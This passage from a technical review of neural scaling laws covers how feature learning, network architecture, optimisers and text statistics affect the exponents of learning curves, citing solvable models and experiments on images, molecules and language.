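| Compute | (a−1)/(b+1) | 2(a−1)/(a+b+1) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Growth of the best model size with compute | 1/(b+1) | 2/(a+b+1) | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In this example, halving the loss takes four times as many steps instead of eight. The time exponent nearly doubles for the hardest targets, and the gain shrinks to zero as a approaches b + 1. The kernels measured on real images in earlier sections all had a below b + 1, so this is the case that matters in practice.

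The lack of change in the exponents for width and reused data largely follows from the assumption that the model can learn its initial features faster but cannot add to them. In a single pass through the data, however, the data exponent improves along with the time exponent.

The new slope appears only after about γ^(−1/(1−x)) units of time, where γ is the relative learning rate of the inner layer. For a = b = 1.5 and γ = 0.01, that is 10,000 units, so a shorter run would show the lazy exponent.

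### Tests on nonlinear networks

Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on networks whose features can move outside their initial span. In the cleanest test, four-layer networks learned functions on a circle. The target's k-th Fourier coefficient fell as a chosen power of k, which sets a, and the activation function sets b. With a = 2, a ReLU network has b = 2 and a predicted time exponent of 0.67, while squaring the ReLU raises b to 4 and lowers the prediction to 0.4. The formula fit the measured slopes well across the targets and activations they tested. On easy targets, stronger feature learning did not change the slope.

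Results on images were mixed. A convolutional network trained on a million synthetic handwritten digits had an exponent of 0.3 in the lazy regime and followed the predicted 0.46 when it learned features. For the residual network on CIFAR-5M, the theory predicts that feature learning raises the exponent from 0.075 to 0.14. With strong feature learning, the loss followed the predicted slope at first but later fell more steeply. Bordelon and colleagues suggest that versions of the model with features outside the initial span might explain the steeper fall.

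They also trained a four-layer transformer on web text. Early in training, the loss fell with roughly twice the lazy exponent when feature learning was strong. This is weaker evidence, because they fitted the lazy exponent to the loss curve instead of computing it from a kernel, and the theory covers squared error, not cross-entropy.

In the formula, the time exponent under feature learning increases with the lazy time exponent, so an architecture with a larger lazy exponent should still have the larger exponent when networks learn features. This prediction has not been tested much, but if it holds, kernel calculations could help to rank architectures even where they give the wrong exponents.

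### Neurons learned one after another

Other models drop the kernel altogether. Their inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in all d directions, so the data give no hint of which directions matter. The target is a sum of one-dimensional functions,

f(x) = Σ c_k · g(v_k · x), with c_k proportional to k^(−β)

where the v_k are unknown, mutually perpendicular directions. The readout weights c_k make some features matter more than others. Feature k contributes a share proportional to k^(−2β) of the target's mean square, so 2β plays the part of the target exponent a.

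Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, trained both layers of a student network on such a target with one fresh example per step. They chose an even function g with no component of degree two, so that a randomly initialised neuron receives almost no signal. Let u be the squared overlap between a neuron and the direction it will learn. If g is a fourth-degree polynomial of this kind, u grows at a rate of about 8cu² while it is small, where c is the readout weight. This gives

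u(t) = u₀/(1 − t/T), with T = 1/(8cu₀)

In a thousand dimensions, u₀ is about 0.001. The overlap reaches only 0.002 at time T/2 and 0.01 at 0.9T, then rises sharply. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time and drops suddenly when the neuron aligns with the target direction.

The sum of many such drops is smooth. Feature k appears after a time proportional to k^β, so by time t the network has found about t^(1/β) features. The remaining ones leave a loss of

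t^(−(2β−1)/β)

for β above 1/2. A student with w neurons can find about w features, up to logarithms, which gives a width exponent of 2β − 1. Balancing the two terms gives a compute exponent of (2β − 1)/(1 + β). For β = 0.8 this is 1/3, and simulations with 1,024 target neurons in 2,048 dimensions gave a slightly steeper slope, because the real sum of features ends.

The data exponent depends on whether the learning rate is fixed or retuned for each run length. At a fixed rate it equals the time exponent, which is 0.75 for β = 0.8. But gradient noise can prevent the network from learning a weak feature, so the rate must fall in proportion to the strength of the weakest feature the run is meant to learn. If the rate is retuned for each run length, feature k takes about k^(2β) examples to learn and the exponent is only 1 − 1/(2β), or 0.375 for the same β. The retuned runs still do at least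 as well at every length, because a fixed rate low enough for the weakest feature delays learning of all the stronger ones. The fixed-rate curve is steeper partly because the network is catching up on those stronger features.

The proof assumes perpendicular directions, very small initial weights and far fewer target neurons than input dimensions, so the student's neurons barely interact while aligning with the target's features, and each feature stops contributing to the error once it is learned. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) treats a quadratic g, for which the neurons interact from the start. It solves the coupled equations for the weight matrix and obtains the same exponents for time and width. If β is below 1/2, neither model gives a power law in width, because the many weak features together make up most of the target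 and the student has to be about as wide as the target network.

The speed-up over lazy training can be enormous. If g is a polynomial of degree 10 whose lowest component has degree 4, a lazy network needs on the order of d^10 examples, whereas the student of Ren and colleagues needs about d³ times a power of the number of target neurons. Much of the benefit of learning features is thus in the coefficient, which depends on d. (The discrete-skills account of language models rests on the same idea of many sudden improvements adding up to a smooth curve.)

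### Plateaus and the spectrum of trained weights

Neither of these analyses includes label noise or a penalty on the weights. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) include both in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime*. They study the network that minimises the penalised training loss, but not how training reaches it.

They solved two architectures by turning each into a known estimation problem. In a diagonal network, each input has its own two weights, u and v, and adds uv times its value to the output. For a given product uv, the minimum of u² + v² is 2|uv|, so a penalty on squared weights becomes a penalty on the absolute size of the product, as in the LASSO, a regression method that sets small coefficients to zero. In a quadratic network, the same penalty favours a weight matrix with few non-zero eigenvalues. Both networks select features,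 and their learning curves have the same exponents when data size is measured in examples for the diagonal network and in examples per input dimension for the quadratic one. The table uses this effective data size, D_e, and holds the weight penalty fixed as data grow.

| Weight penalty | Effective data size | Source of the error | Data exponent | Value for β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Well below d | Features not yet found | 1 − 1/(2β) | 0.5 |
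| Weak | Approaching d | Fitted label noise | Error rises to a peak | – |
| Weak | Above d | Fitted label noise | 1 | 1 |
| Strong | Small | Penalty removes every feature | 0 | 0 |
| Strong | Larger | Penalty removes weak features | 2 − 1/β | 1 |
| Strong | Larger still | Penalty shrinks all features | 2 | 2 |
| Strong | Very large | Label noise | 1 | 1 |

The same target can thus give exponents from 0 to 2, as in kernel regression with a ridge. The error can start rising well before its peak. For a quadratic network with β = 1 and d = 1,000, noise starts to dominate the error at about d^(4/9), or 21, examples per dimension, while the peak is at around 1,000. Both figures leave out constant factors. At the peak, making the penalty ten times weaker makes the error almost five times as large.

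Tuning the penalty removes both the peak and the plateau due to over-regularisation. The exponent is then 1 − 1/(2β) until D_e reaches about d^(2β), and 1 afterwards. No estimator can improve on these exponents.

The eigenvalues of the trained quadratic network's weight matrix are those of the target matrix plus random noise, lowered by a threshold and cut off at zero. Eigenvalues well separated from the rest correspond to learned features, and the bulk near zero is fitted noise. With enough data, the network recovers the whole target spectrum, and the density of eigenvalues of size s falls as s^(−(1+1/β)). Defilippis and colleagues offer this as an explanation for reports that networks with heavy-tailed weight spectra generalise better. In this model, the tail results from learning many features, and β can be calculated from its slope. The CIFAR-10 classifiers of Guth and colleagues do not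 fit this model, because their weight spectra decay exponentially.

The 2025 calculations use formulas outside the range where they have been proved, though simulations with 100 to 800 input dimensions agreed closely. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) has since proved the tuned exponent for a broad class of even functions g with a degree-two component. Feature k becomes detectable at about k^(2β) · d examples, and a spectral method that requires no knowledge of g finds it. Without the degree-two component, label noise can slow this kind of algorithm enough to change its exponent, even though the data probably contain enough information for the faster rate.

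### From finding features to refining them

The change to an exponent of 1 is clearest in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, by Nguyen and Barbier (2026). They let the number of target neurons, n, grow in proportion to the input dimension, and asked how well the best possible learner could do if it knew the activation function, the readout weights and the noise level, but not the directions v_k. The activation, like every odd function, has no degree-two component.

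The learner can recover feature k only if

(D/d) · c_k²/(σ² + error)

exceeds a threshold set by the activation, where σ² is the noise variance. The other features' remaining error counts as extra noise. As D grows, features cross the threshold one by one, and the number found, K, is about (D/d)^(1/(2β)) until it reaches n. Each feature found has d weights to estimate and contributes an error of about d/D. The features not yet found contribute no more than the same order, so

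error ∝ K · d/D

The error falls as D^(1/(2β)−1) while K is growing, and as 1/D once K reaches n. The table shows this for β = 1, 100 neurons and 200 dimensions, with all constants set to one.

| Examples | Features found | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 200,000 | 32 | 0.032 |
| 2 million | 100 | 0.01 |
| 20 million | 100 | 0.001 |

The later phase recovers the universal exponent because the number of quantities to estimate is fixed, as it is for the probability table learned by counting. In the earlier phase, the number of weights worth estimating keeps growing. In the example, the universal phase begins only when there are 2 million training examples to estimate 20,000 weights, which is far outside the overparametrised regime.

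Nguyen and Barbier also trained ordinary students with Adam on a target of this size. As student width increased, the error fell with an exponent close to 2β − 1 up to a critical width, then rose as wider students fitted noise. With 40,000 examples, a narrower student had a lower error than one with all 100 neurons. Students near the best width followed both predicted data exponents, but they never learned roughly 5 per cent of the weakest features, which flattened the error curve at the end. This failure may reflect a limit of efficient algorithms or of this training set-up.

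The derivation relies on unproved assumptions about how features interact. Simulations of the ideal learner matched the predicted errors, but they started with the K strongest features in place, so they did not test the predicted value of K.

### From one hidden layer to many

For targets built from ranked features, the data exponent in these models is 1 − 1/(2β) with the best tuning, whether or not the activation is quadratic and whether the target has a few neurons or as many as there are dimensions. The exponent is therefore universal across activations and widths, but it still depends on the target through β. Setting 2β = a gives (a − 1)/a, the exponent for kernel regression with noisy labels and the best ridge. Learning features therefore keeps the same formula here but replaces the kernel's fixed eigenvectors with the target's own directions, along which the target's power may decay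 much faster.

It is an open question whether β corresponds to anything in real data. In the models, the readout weights follow a power law by assumption, the inputs have no structure, and the features are independent, so no feature builds on another. Nguyen and Barbier cite power laws in word frequencies and natural image spectra as motivation, but concede that neither measures the importance of features.

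Their extension to two hidden layers is a reason for caution, because the slow phase with its target-dependent exponent disappears. The learner finds nothing until D is about n₁d, where n₁ is the width of the first hidden layer. Beyond that point the error falls as n₁d/D, and the readout weights affect only the coefficient. This happens because every feature in the second layer depends on the whole first layer, so the learner must estimate all n₁d first-layer weights at once, and the error from estimating them dominates.

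A deep network trained on images or text may not behave this way either, since its early layers may have strong and weak features of their own. But if one extra layer can replace a target-dependent exponent with the universal one, we can't assume that the value 1 − 1/(2β) holds for deep networks. The claim that feature learning steepens the loss curve over training time has firmer support, because Bordelon and colleagues observed it in deep networks trained on digits, photographs and text.

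## Does the architecture change the exponent or only the coefficient?

In the theory of local kernels, the locality of a convolutional network changes the exponent, while weight sharing changes only the coefficient. Locality means that each unit responds to a small patch of the input, and weight sharing means that the layer applies the same filter to every patch. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021) calculated both effects on the learning curve in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*.

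Their target is a sum of random functions, each of which depends on a patch of neighbouring coordinates in a d-dimensional input. The learner is regression without a ridge, and its kernel has the form of the neural tangent kernel of a convolutional network with one hidden layer and filters of size s. If the filters are at least as large as the target's patches, the data exponent is

α_D = h/s

where h measures the smoothness of the target (h above 2n means at least n derivatives). The formula holds up to a ceiling set by the kernel's own smoothness. The input dimension d does not appear in it. A fully connected network is the case s = d, with an exponent of h/d.

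For kernels on a torus, counting waves explains the difference. The eigenvectors of a local kernel are waves over only s coordinates, so D examples resolve frequencies up to about D^(1/s), compared with D^(1/d) for a fully connected kernel. The target's power above frequency n falls as n^(−h), so the error is D^(−h/s) for the local kernel and D^(−h/d) for the fully connected one.

The table compares the two kernels for h = 1, nine input coordinates and filters of size 3.

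| | Local kernel | Fully connected kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Data exponent | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Increase in data that halves the error | 8 times | 512 times |
| Increase in data that cuts the error tenfold | 1,000 times | 1 billion times |

Without weight sharing, a local kernel has to learn the same function separately at every position. With nine overlapping patches, it needs nine times as many examples to reach any given error, but the exponent stays at 1/3. Weight sharing reduces the number of examples needed by a fixed factor, whereas the reduction from locality grows as the error falls.

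Filters of size 5 would give an exponent of 1/5 even if the target's patches had size 3, because a fixed kernel cannot learn which coordinates matter. If the filters are smaller than the patches, the kernel cannot represent the target and the error levels off.

The derivation uses heuristic methods from physics, but simulations with 100 to 1,000 examples already followed the predicted exponents. On CIFAR-10, kernels with smaller filters also had steeper learning curves. The theory covers lazy networks with one hidden layer. A network that learns features might find the relevant patches without built-in locality, so the advantage of building it in could be smaller in practice.

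### Rotational symmetry in models of atomic forces

The largest measured effect of architecture on the exponents comes from networks that predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. When a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it and the energy stays the same. An equivariant network has this rule built in, while an unconstrained network has to learn it from examples.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained one unconstrained and three equivariant architectures on the same 34 million molecules, using each molecule once. They increased the width of each architecture and adjusted the learning rate to match, keeping depth and batch size fixed. They tuned three of the architectures at about a million parameters and used published settings for the fourth, eSEN.

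| Network | How it represents geometry | α_D | α_N | α_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

Halving the loss takes about 130 times as much compute for the unconstrained network but only 6 times as much for eSEN. The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical hardware instead of counting operations, so the extra time equivariant operations take does not cancel the gain.

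The four architectures differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC, for example, combines information from four atoms in each message. But a narrower comparison within eSEN supports the same conclusion, since raising its maximum tensor order from 2 to 4 also improved the compute exponent.

Teaching the symmetry through training did not have the same effect. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network with an added penalty, computed on five random rotations of each molecule. The data exponent rose slightly, the model-size exponent fell and the compute exponent stayed the same. The penalty made training less efficient overall because each example took six times as much compute to process. In another experiment, they trained for 100 passes over 1 per cent of the data, and randomly rotating the molecules prevented overfitting. This restored the unconstrained network's compute exponent of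 0.14 but did not raise it. Averaging predictions over rotated copies at test time improved only the coefficient.

The fits assume that the irreducible loss is close to zero, and the joint fits in data and model size are consistent with this. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) points out that some architectures could still have a small positive irreducible loss. If the unconstrained network had one, its exponents would look too small, but that loss would have to be substantial to account for a nearly threefold difference in the compute exponent.

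Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite a 2025 paper by Johann Brehmer and colleagues, who also found larger data exponents for equivariant networks. On their task, however, the unconstrained networks had the larger model-size exponent and could match the equivariant ones when given rotated training data and enough compute.

### Ten architectures for language

The evidence from language is harder to interpret. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten kinds of network on the same web text with the same tokeniser, optimiser and number of steps. For each architecture, they fitted a straight line to loss against compute and reported its slope. The ordinary transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, compared with 0.32 for lightweight convolutions and 0.25 for Performer, a transformer with an approximation of attention that needs less compute. Most variants that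 changed the transformer only slightly had slopes between 0.43 and 0.50.

These slopes measure the fall in loss per tenfold increase in compute, so they are not power-law exponents. The five published losses for the ordinary transformer give a slope of 0.54, but a power law fitted to them without an irreducible term has an exponent of about 0.12. Unlike the exponent, the slope depends on the coefficient. If two architectures have the same exponent and irreducible loss but one has twice the coefficient, its loss falls twice as fast.

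At the smallest size, the transformer had a loss of 2.47 and the convolutional network 2.50, with almost equal compute. At the largest size, the losses were 1.49 and 1.75, even though the convolutional network used a fifth more compute. A larger coefficient alone cannot explain the wider gap, because it would multiply the reducible loss by the same factor at both sizes.

The convolutional network could have a smaller exponent or a higher irreducible loss. A higher irreducible loss might arise as it does in the kernel theory, where filters that are too small for the target leave an error that more data cannot remove. Another possible cause is the training recipe, which closely followed the one for T5, a transformer, and may have suited large convolutional networks badly. Tay and colleagues also warn that their scaling of the largest Switch Transformer, which activates only some of its parameters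 for each token, was far from optimal.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

Recent comparisons of recurrent networks with transformers mostly show a change in the coefficient. A recurrent network compresses earlier tokens into a state of fixed size, while a transformer's attention can access every earlier token. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a transformer, a recurrent network and a hybrid in which every fourth layer is a transformer layer. All three were trained on the same data with the same optimiser settings, at sizes from 60 million to about a billion parameters. The table gives the exponents from fitting the Chinchilla formula to each architecture separately.

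| Architecture | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Hybrid | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Recurrent only | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The paper calls these exponents "statistically indistinguishable" and attributes the hybrid's advantage to a lower data coefficient. It estimates that the hybrid needs 1.3 to 1.9 times fewer tokens than the transformer at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The data exponents are close, but the model-size exponents differ more. Halving the model-size term takes 16 times as many parameters at an exponent of 0.252 and 44 times as many at 0.183. Each architecture had only 35 losses, so the confidence intervals were too wide to compare individual coefficients. To compare them, the researchers gave all three architectures the same exponents and refitted the rest. The results are compatible with common exponents, but they do not rule out a difference large enough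 to matter.

The architectures do differ in what they can compute. In artificial tests, the transformer failed to track a state through many updates, the recurrent network failed to recall single items from long lists, and the hybrid succeeded at both. *Olmo Hybrid* argues that a more capable architecture can learn a larger share of the many small tasks that text contains, which would lower the data coefficient. This would explain how an architecture can gain abilities without a steeper loss curve.

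A larger comparison gives a similar result. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports 672 training runs with transformers and xLSTM, a recurrent architecture, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion training tokens. At 22 tokens per parameter, the compute exponent was 0.050 for transformers and 0.047 for xLSTM. At higher ratios, the exponents stayed between 0.046 and 0.049. The xLSTM models had a lower loss at every compute budget, so their advantage was in the coefficient.

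These fits have no irreducible term, so the exponents describe the total loss and could hide a difference in the reducible part. The shared training recipe came from an earlier xLSTM model, and some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM.

However, the advantage plausibly comes from how compute grows with text length. Attention needs compute proportional to the square of the length, while a recurrent layer needs compute proportional to the length itself, so an xLSTM model can be larger for a given compute budget. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against model size for the compute-optimal models, both architectures fell close to a single line.

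Other language experiments also found similar data exponents across architectures, as Hestness and colleagues had for two recurrent designs. According to Wang's summary, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that data exponents in machine translation stayed mostly stable when they changed the architecture, filtered the data or added random noise, but got worse when they added machine-translated training text (back-translation). *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts a data exponent of about 0.18 for the Tiny Stories data from properties of the text alone. The measured scaling was compatible with this prediction for both GPT-2-style transformers and a newer Llama-style design.

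### Width and depth within one architecture

The shape of a network can change the measured data exponent even when its type stays the same. Bahri and colleagues trained residual networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, varying the depth from 10 to 40 layers and the width by a factor of 12. The data exponent increased with width up to a certain point and then stopped changing, while depth had only a mild effect.

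Finite width can bend the data curve, which probably explains the width effect. If so, width determines whether an experiment measures the data-limited exponent. A comparison of two architectures therefore needs models wide enough that the data exponent no longer changes with width.

### Optimisers

In solvable models, changing the optimiser can change the time exponent, but it is unclear whether this happens in language models. Wang describes a 2026 study in which Volkova and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula separately for each optimiser and found that the data did not determine the parameters well. Their forecasts became more stable when they used the same exponents for all the optimisers and rescaled the resources by a different constant factor for each one.

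Multiplying the effective amount of data by a constant is equivalent to changing the coefficient. If an optimiser makes every token worth two, a data term with an exponent of 0.3 falls by 19 per cent at every data size. Sharing exponents gives better forecasts, so it is a sensible default, but the better forecasts are not independent evidence that the exponents are equal. Wang cites Ramani and Jain (2026), who found that the fitted model-size exponent of random-feature models depended on the optimiser. It is not known whether this holds for networks that learn features.

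Internal differences between networks are not enough to show whether the architecture changes the exponent. Wang reports that Jha and Reagen (2026) compared optimisers including AdamW, Muon and Dion in GPT-style models, and found that the effective number of directions the networks used grew with width at different rates. Networks trained with AdamW and Dion differed in this number even when their losses were nearly the same.

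### When should the architecture matter?

The kernel theory suggests that an architecture should raise the exponent if its built-in symmetry or locality lowers the effective dimension of the task, and should otherwise change only the coefficient.

A symmetry changes the exponent only if it reduces the dimension of the inputs. Shifting a pattern among nine positions is a finite symmetry, which divides the possible inputs into nine equivalent parts but leaves their dimension unchanged. A network that treats all nine positions alike therefore has one ninth as much of the input space to cover. Rotations in three-dimensional space form a continuous family with three dimensions, so a network that treats all orientations alike has three fewer dimensions to cover.

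| Comparison | Does the first design lower the dimension? | Main change observed |
|---|---|---|
| Local and fully connected kernels | Yes, from d to s | Exponent |
| Kernels with and without weight sharing | No | Coefficient |
| Equivariant and unconstrained force models | Yes, by three | Exponent |
| eSEN and EGNN | No, both have the same rotational symmetry | Exponent |
| Recurrent or hybrid networks and transformers | Not in any known way | Coefficient |

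Wang also cites a 2025 study with a consistent result. Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on artificial languages built from small groups of symbols nested inside larger ones. Convolutional networks, whose local filters match this structure, improved faster with scale than transformers.

Reducing the dimension can explain only part of the difference in exponents between the force models. The molecules have about 27 atoms on average, or 78 coordinates once their centre is fixed. Removing three rotations leaves 75, so an exponent inversely proportional to dimension would rise by 4 per cent, but the data exponent of eSEN is 2.4 times that of the unconstrained network. All three equivariant networks also remove the same rotations, yet their data exponents range from 0.39 to 0.75. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh likewise conclude that symmetry probably does more than reduce the dimension.

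Another exception is a transformer that runs its middle layers twice. *SMELT* (Wang, 2026) reports that this design had a steeper compute-optimal loss curve than an ordinary transformer with nearly the same number of parameters and operations per token. Repeating layers does not obviously lower the task's dimension. The two models also differed in width and attention settings, so the repetition may not be the cause.

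Wang's broader account allows two networks with the same symmetry to have different exponents. If the target's kth most important component has power k^(−a), and a network with N parameters has learned the N^ρ most important components, the remaining loss falls as N^(−ρ(a−1)). The exponents therefore differ if ρ differs. For a = 2, raising ρ from 0.5 to 1 raises the exponent from 0.5 to 1. If a network learns less important components before more important ones, ρ no longer determines the exponent uniquely.

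It is difficult to measure ρ without inferring it from the loss curve. Wang proposes experiments that would do this but has not yet run them on networks. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) similarly notes that researchers have no precise way to compare architectures other than by training and evaluating them.

The force-model results do not directly conflict with Liu and Gore's proposal that language models share fixed exponents, because predicting energies and forces is a different kind of task. The proposed time exponent depends on softmax, which turns a language model's scores into probabilities, and on targets in which a few outcomes have most of the probability.

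Varying the size of the molecules would test more directly whether equivariance raises the exponent by reducing the dimension. A molecule of three atoms has six coordinates once its centre is fixed, and removing the rotations leaves three, so equivariance should double the exponent. For molecules of 27 atoms, equivariance should barely change the exponent. If the exponent rises as much for large molecules as for small ones, the reduction in dimension is not the main cause.

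## Can the exponent for language be computed from the text?

Language models with different architectures often have nearly the same data exponent, which suggests that the exponent may come from the text. For two small collections of English text, a formula based on two statistics of the text gives the data exponent to within measurement error. One of the two statistics still has to be estimated from trained models, and no one seems to have tested the whole formula on a larger corpus.

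The formula belongs to a family of explanations based on the observation that networks learn common patterns before rare ones and that language has a very long tail of rare patterns. More data therefore always uncovers a few more of them.

### Learning every item at first sight

The simplest learner of this kind only memorises. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) considered a stream of labelled items, such as words sorted into classes, in which each item always has the same label. The learner stores every item it sees, so it makes an error only the first time an item appears.

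If item i has probability p_i, a random sample of D examples misses it with probability (1 − p_i)^D. The expected error is therefore

error = Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)^D

The factor (1 − p_i)^D is close to 0 for items much more common than 1/D and close to 1 for items much rarer than that. The error is thus roughly the total probability of the items rarer than 1/D. If p_i falls as i^(−(1+s)), with s above 0, those are the items beyond rank D^(1/(1+s)), and their total probability is

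Σ i^(−(1+s)) over i > D^(1/(1+s)), which is proportional to D^(−s/(1+s))

so α_D = s/(1 + s). With a = 1 + s, this is (a − 1)/a, the exponent for kernel regression with noisy labels and the best ridge. In both cases D examples reveal the components larger than about 1/D.

For s = 1, the probabilities fall as 1/i². After D examples the learner has met roughly the √D most common items, so the error falls as D^(−1/2). Hutter's more exact calculation gives 0.886 · D^(−1/2), which is 0.089 after 100 examples and 0.0089 after 10,000. Brill's clusters of data had an exponent of 1/2 for the same reason. For s = 0.1, the tail is much heavier, so the exponent drops to 0.09 and halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many examples.

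Zou and colleagues proved that the exponent stays the same if the learner needs to see an item several times before learning it. But an exponent below 1 requires a heavy-tailed distribution of items. With m equally common items, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m), and if the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the exponent is 1.

Applying this to language requires choosing what counts as an item. Single words give the wrong answer because, by Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word falls roughly as 1/k, which would put both s and the exponent close to 0. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, also starts from word frequencies but reaches neural scaling through two intermediate steps. Heaps' law describes how the number of distinct words grows as a power of the length of a text, and Hilberg's hypothesis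 describes a similar power law for the information that neighbouring stretches of text share.

Word frequencies may also affect the exponent for width. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) solved a model that predicts each token from the previous one, using fixed random embeddings. The Zipf exponent and the vocabulary size determine how the model's loss falls with width, and the predicted curves closely matched experiments on Wikipedia and web text. However, the model uses only one token of context, far less than a language model does.

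### Skills instead of words

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced the words with skills. They assume that a network's knowledge consists of units, or quanta, that it either has or lacks, such as a fact or the ability to continue a sequence of numbers. They also assume that the network learns the most frequently used quanta first, and that a quantum's frequency of use falls with its rank k as k^(−(1+s)).

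If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a network can hold is proportional to N. The missing ones leave a loss proportional to N^(−s). If every quantum needs the same number of relevant examples, Hutter's argument applies unchanged. This gives

α_N = s and α_D = s/(1 + s) = α_N/(1 + α_N)

Training for a single pass gives the same data exponent if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

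Havrilla and Liao's manifold formulas imply the same relation between the two exponents, so measured exponents that fit it would not favour the quanta model over the geometric explanation. But the relation underestimates the refitted Chinchilla data exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quanta model predicts α_N well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

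Michaud and colleagues first tested the mechanism on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to decide whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. They set the subtask frequencies so that s was 0.4, which predicts exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data. Networks with one hidden layer followed both predictions, though the results for parameters were noisier. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, while the average over all subtasks fell smoothly. The mechanism therefore works when the data consist of separate tasks.

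Michaud and colleagues measured α_N = 0.083 on six Pythia language models, which implies that the frequencies of the quanta fall with a slope of −1.083 on a log-log plot. To find the quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. They grouped tokens whose losses had similar gradients, on the assumption that similar gradients indicate a shared internal mechanism. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. They found that the group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more.

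That is equally compatible with −1.083 and with −1.35, the slope that the refitted Chinchilla exponent would imply. The value 0.083 is also probably too low, because it describes the total loss, not just the reducible part. The group sizes are too uncertain to show which exponent is right.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that knowledge comes in discrete units, or quanta, which Michaud and colleagues call probably their riskiest assumption. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They suggest that many quanta contribute to each of these tokens, but enough small quanta can describe any smooth curve.

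Newer evidence makes sudden learning more plausible. Wang, Yang and colleagues tracked the losses of individual tokens in over 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens (*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, 2026). A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped within a limited stretch of training and then settled on a lower plateau. The same token's loss dropped at similar times in three independent runs.

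The drops had similar shapes whether they came early or late, and their timing followed a heavy-tailed distribution. Combining an average drop with this distribution reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve as training steps, data or model size increased. Wang and colleagues also gave more weight to training text whose tokens were about to be learned, which made the validation loss fall 11 per cent faster. Their decomposition explains why the loss curve is smooth, but they measured the learning times on trained models. Computing the curve's exponent from the text would require a way to predict when a model will learn each token.

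### From usable context to an exponent

Hutter and Michaud treat language as a list of separate items. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes their approach as based on memorising the data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart, starts instead from the context before each token. In their theory, more training data lets a model use tokens further back.

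A model can use a token n places back only if the training data are large enough to reveal how it affects the next token. For each distance n, Cagnetta and colleagues tabulate how much more or less often each pair of tokens occurs at that distance than expected by chance. They measure how strongly tokens at that distance depend on each other by the table's largest singular value, the size of its strongest pattern. This strength falls as n^(−β), where β is the correlation exponent.

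A table estimated from D tokens contains random errors of order D^(−1/2). The strongest pattern stands out from these errors once n^(−β) exceeds D^(−1/2), up to constants. The training data therefore reveal dependencies up to a distance of

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The other statistic is the conditional entropy H_n, the uncertainty about the next token that remains when one knows the n tokens before it. It falls towards the irreducible loss H_∞ as

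H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

where γ is the entropy exponent. A model that makes good use of the last n* tokens and no use of earlier ones has a loss close to H_n at n = n*, so

L(D) − H_∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

and α_D = γ/(2β). The exponent is larger if distant correlations stay strong, because they are then easier to detect, or if the entropy approaches its limit quickly. With β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, ten times as much text extends the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and cuts the reducible loss by 35 per cent.

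### Predicted and measured exponents

The two corpora were TinyStories, which consists of synthetic stories, and WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. Counting pairs of tokens is enough to measure β, but γ can't be measured by counting because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length.

Cagnetta and colleagues therefore estimated γ from trained language models. A model's average loss on tokens with n predecessors is an upper bound on H_n, and for short contexts it stopped changing as the training set grew. For TinyStories, they fitted γ using the losses at context lengths of 1 to 16 tokens, but for WikiText they used only the first three points because the losses for longer contexts had not clearly converged.

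| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
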